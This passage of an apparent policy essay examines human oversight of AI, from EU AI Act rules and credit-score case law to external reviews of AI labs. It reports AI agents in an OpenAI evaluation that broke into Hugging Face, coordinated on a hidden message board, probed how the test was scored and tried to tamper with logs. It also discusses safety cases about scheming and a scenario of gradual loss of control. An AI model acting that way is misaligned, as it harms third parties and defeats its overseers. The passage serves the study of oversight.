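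The duty will also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrongly approved refusal could be an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier add that for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Tests with planted errors would avoid this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for complying with the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Those standards could also require such tests.

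Most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because of this delay. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 14 would have started to apply. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws.

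Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably oppose compulsory tests of reviewers. There will be no evidence on whether Article 14 helps anyone catch more errors until suppliers have to comply.

The Act also has gaps where errors are especially hard to notice. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. A supplier can also argue that a system is not high-risk because it only performs a "preparatory task" for a decision and does not profile anyone. A tool that summarises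 interviews might qualify for this exemption, even though a sentence missing from the summary could decide the case.

### When a score settles the decision

The EU's highest court has considered a similar argument about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, and she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

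EU data protection law prohibits decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, a law with safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, nobody would have to explain it, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

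The reasoning could apply beyond credit. If the benefits officer accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations to refuse a claim, a claimant could argue that the AI made the decision. The department would reply that the officer can open the file and sometimes does. A court would learn more from how often she rejects wrong recommendations planted to test her than from how often she accepts the AI's recommendations. If judges looked only at the acceptance rate, a department could protect itself by having officers overturn a few more recommendations, whether or not they were wrong.

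OQ complained to the data protection regulator in October 2018, and the EU court ruled five years later. In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA has since introduced a score based on 12 published factors instead of about 250 pieces of data. PwC Legal describes this as a response to concerns intensified by the EU rulings. SCHUFA may have had other reasons, but the case is good evidence that a right to an explanation can help change a whole system. The change is also slow. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of companies have switched from its old industry scores, and SCHUFA expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026.

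People can know the factors behind a credit score and still not understand it. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen from "very good" to "good" or lower, although they could see no change in their finances. Complaints cannot show how common this is. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, question whether another EU ruling, about a company that refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month phone contract, improves transparency. An explanation can help someone correct a mistake in her own data, but it will not show her whether many other people have the same problem.

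### Reports, records and a second supplier

Other rules would reveal different things to different people.

| Rule | What it reveals | Who learns of it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident reporting | Serious harm that somebody has linked to the AI | A regulator | Usually within 15 days of discovery under the AI Act |
| Decision records | What the AI recommended and what the reviewer did | Auditors and courts | When they ask, if the record still exists |
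| Explanation and appeal | The reasons for one decision | The person affected, then a tribunal | Weeks to years |
| A second supplier | Cases on which two systems disagree | The office | The same day, if it runs both |

The 15-day reporting period starts only when somebody becomes aware of an incident, and people often fail to report harm they have seen. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events in its sample that harmed patients, often because they did not think the event counted as reportable. A misleading AI summary is less obvious than a fall or an infection. Still, a regulator can combine reports from hospitals that would each have seen only an isolated error.

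Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments keep records of how AI contributed to decisions. For a benefits refusal, a useful record would include the system version, the evidence it read, its recommendation, how long the officer had the file open and her reason for agreeing. If a software update turned out to ignore foreign pensions, an auditor could then find every affected case in an afternoon. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That minimum is too short for failures that take years to correct. After the first warning, correction took five years in Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, and 19 years in Horizon. No study appears to have measured whether decision records help institutions find faults sooner.

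An appeal goes to an independent judge, but most people never appeal. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. That would help the asylum claimant who never learns that a summary exists, but Britain is not bound by the Act. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that such laws mostly address harm to individuals and provide few ways to assess what happens to an institution as a whole.

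They also recommend that governments buy AI from more than one supplier, partly so that one developer's values do not shape the whole administration. A second system can also serve as a check. If an office that decides 12,000 cases a year ran 600 of them through both systems, and the systems disagreed on 8%, staff would have 48 files to reopen, which would take 12 hours at 15 minutes each. The check would still miss errors that both systems make.

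The benefit of having a second supplier is clearer when one fails completely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, while machines that did not run its software kept working. A second AI contract gives an office the same protection only if its staff have practised using the second system.

### AI laboratories as a test case

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Staff at these companies probably understand AI systems better than anyone else, so if they can lose track of what AI is doing, a benefits office is unlikely to do better.

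In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both great skill at evading oversight and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that it had too little of either. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the safety case, with little contact with the company.

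They found the first step unproven, because events like the CrowdStrike outage show that one bad change can do enormous damage without stealth. On the second step, they judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use. They also criticised DeepMind for not specifying how people would oversee the model. These objections concern the argument and do not show that the model was dangerous.

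The reviewers also described how a company could lose control of a model that is aligned, meaning it tries to do what its developers want. A team starts by having the model write documentation and review code. The model does well, so the team checks it less and hands over work that senior engineers used to do. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, and the organisation "loses the ability to recognise when something has gone wrong". The reviewers considered this highly plausible without strong countermeasures, but they constructed the scenario themselves and had no evidence that it had happened at DeepMind.

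Their review appeared in April 2026, 11 months after the safety case. DeepMind had claimed that its conclusions would hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. A review this late can improve the next safety case, but it cannot affect the decision the original was meant to support.

### What investigators found at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from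 one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Agents used the board for at least a week, from 7 to 13 July, and were active inside Hugging Face's systems for four and a half days. By 22 July the public knew that the intruders came from an OpenAI evaluation. The independent report followed on 26 August, about six weeks after the activity ended. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, whereas early accounts had described them as cheating to find the answers. So hiding the answers better would not stop agents from probing the scoring.

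A company full of experts did not prevent hundreds of agents from coordinating for days. Its staff may still have had the skill to recognise the problem but not been looking at the right logs. Afterwards, Hugging Face's staff used their own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. But Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, so an institution should keep its records of what an AI did where the AI cannot change them.

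OpenAI set the dates the investigators would cover and could redact their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions disclosed in the report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms for access", and wanted access like that of America's National Transportation Safety Board. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence after a plane crash and publishes its own findings, but its investigations usually take a year or more.

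METR has called for deeper inquiries into, for example, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Observers inside the companies

Outside observers embedded in an AI company can examine its work without waiting for an incident. Anthropic announced one such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced another in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors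 by 31 December 2026, as part of a voluntary accord signed in September.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access similar to employees' | An agreed scope for each organisation | Depends on contracts and later standards |
| Independence | Outside nonprofit, admitted by Anthropic | Outside organisations, admitted by OpenAI | Each company hires its own |
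| Freedom to publish | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Depends on contracts and later standards |

The METR staff at Anthropic have the best chance of finding something that nobody thought to ask about, because they can move around much as employees do. An assessor with an agreed scope may never see a problem outside it. But OpenAI has let in four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and one may notice what another overlooks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and less freedom to publish.

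METR is in both companies and also investigated the Hugging Face incident, so it can compare laboratories. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But if the same small organisation monitors every laboratory, the problems it overlooks could go unnoticed at all of them.

The accord covers the most companies but has the vaguest terms. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

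Outside review can change what a company says about itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI that does AI research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect its updated review. This is evidence of more accurate reporting, which is easier to achieve than safer conduct.

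Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, whose record is mixed. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although one American regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information and that the regulator had missed warning signs. Supervision can still reduce risk. In 1983 a regional regulator of savings banks moved its office from Arkansas to Texas and lost many of its examiners. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later found that the banks it supervised took more risks as a result, and more of them failed. Bank examiners can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR's main power is to publish.

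### Capture, paperwork and cost

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors repeat the arrangement that led to false pollution reports in Gujarat. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigned auditors at random. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access and may soften a report to keep it. The report on OpenAI's agents was unflattering, so this has not obviously happened, but outsiders cannot see what an evaluator left out.

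Rules can also produce documents without oversight, as Ben Green warned about policies that require a human reviewer. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to publish a bias audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether their tools qualify.

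Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full description of their safeguards would help people get around those safeguards. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a company should at least state that confidential evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. They also worry that criticising a published safety case could discourage companies from publishing the next one. DeepMind got a critical review partly because it had disclosed more than most companies do. Compulsory disclosure would remove this disadvantage for the more open companies.

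Time is a bigger obstacle to reviewing safety cases than money. If six companies each released five important models a year, reviewing every safety case at four person-months each would take 120 person-months, or ten people working full time. That would cost the companies very little. But each review would take about three months unless more people worked on it at once, and companies under commercial pressure do not want to delay a release that long.

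### Journalists, statisticians and researchers

Journalists usually have no access to an institution's systems, but the institution does not decide what they investigate. Some evidence suggests that their attention changes behaviour. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter found that after a local American newspaper closed, penalties for misconduct at company sites in the area rose by about 15%. But a newspaper can explain a toxic leak more easily than a pattern of omissions in AI summaries.

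Statistical offices can count results that a department does not control, such as evictions, hospital readmissions and successful appeals, so they could find harm even if nobody complained. But national figures are too coarse to reveal a small fault. Even in a single region that normally has 5,000 evictions a year, another 60 caused by wrongful AI refusals of benefits would not stand out, because the number could easily vary by more than 70 from one year to the next by chance. Linking benefit decisions to later evictions would make the harm easier to find, if privacy law allowed it.

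National statistical offices need protection too. A government that wants an independent check on its AI has to pay for surveys whose results may embarrass it. In 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its main employment figures after the response rate to the underlying survey fell to about 17%. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it released weak employment figures.

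Independent researchers can learn a lot from published documents. Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from what DeepMind had published, and Christopher Rudge needed only a public report to spot the invented book in Deloitte's review. A department could make such work possible without letting anyone into its offices by publishing the results of its planted-error tests, its reversals on appeal and the dates on which it changed its AI system. A researcher could then check whether refusals or reversals jumped after one of those dates.
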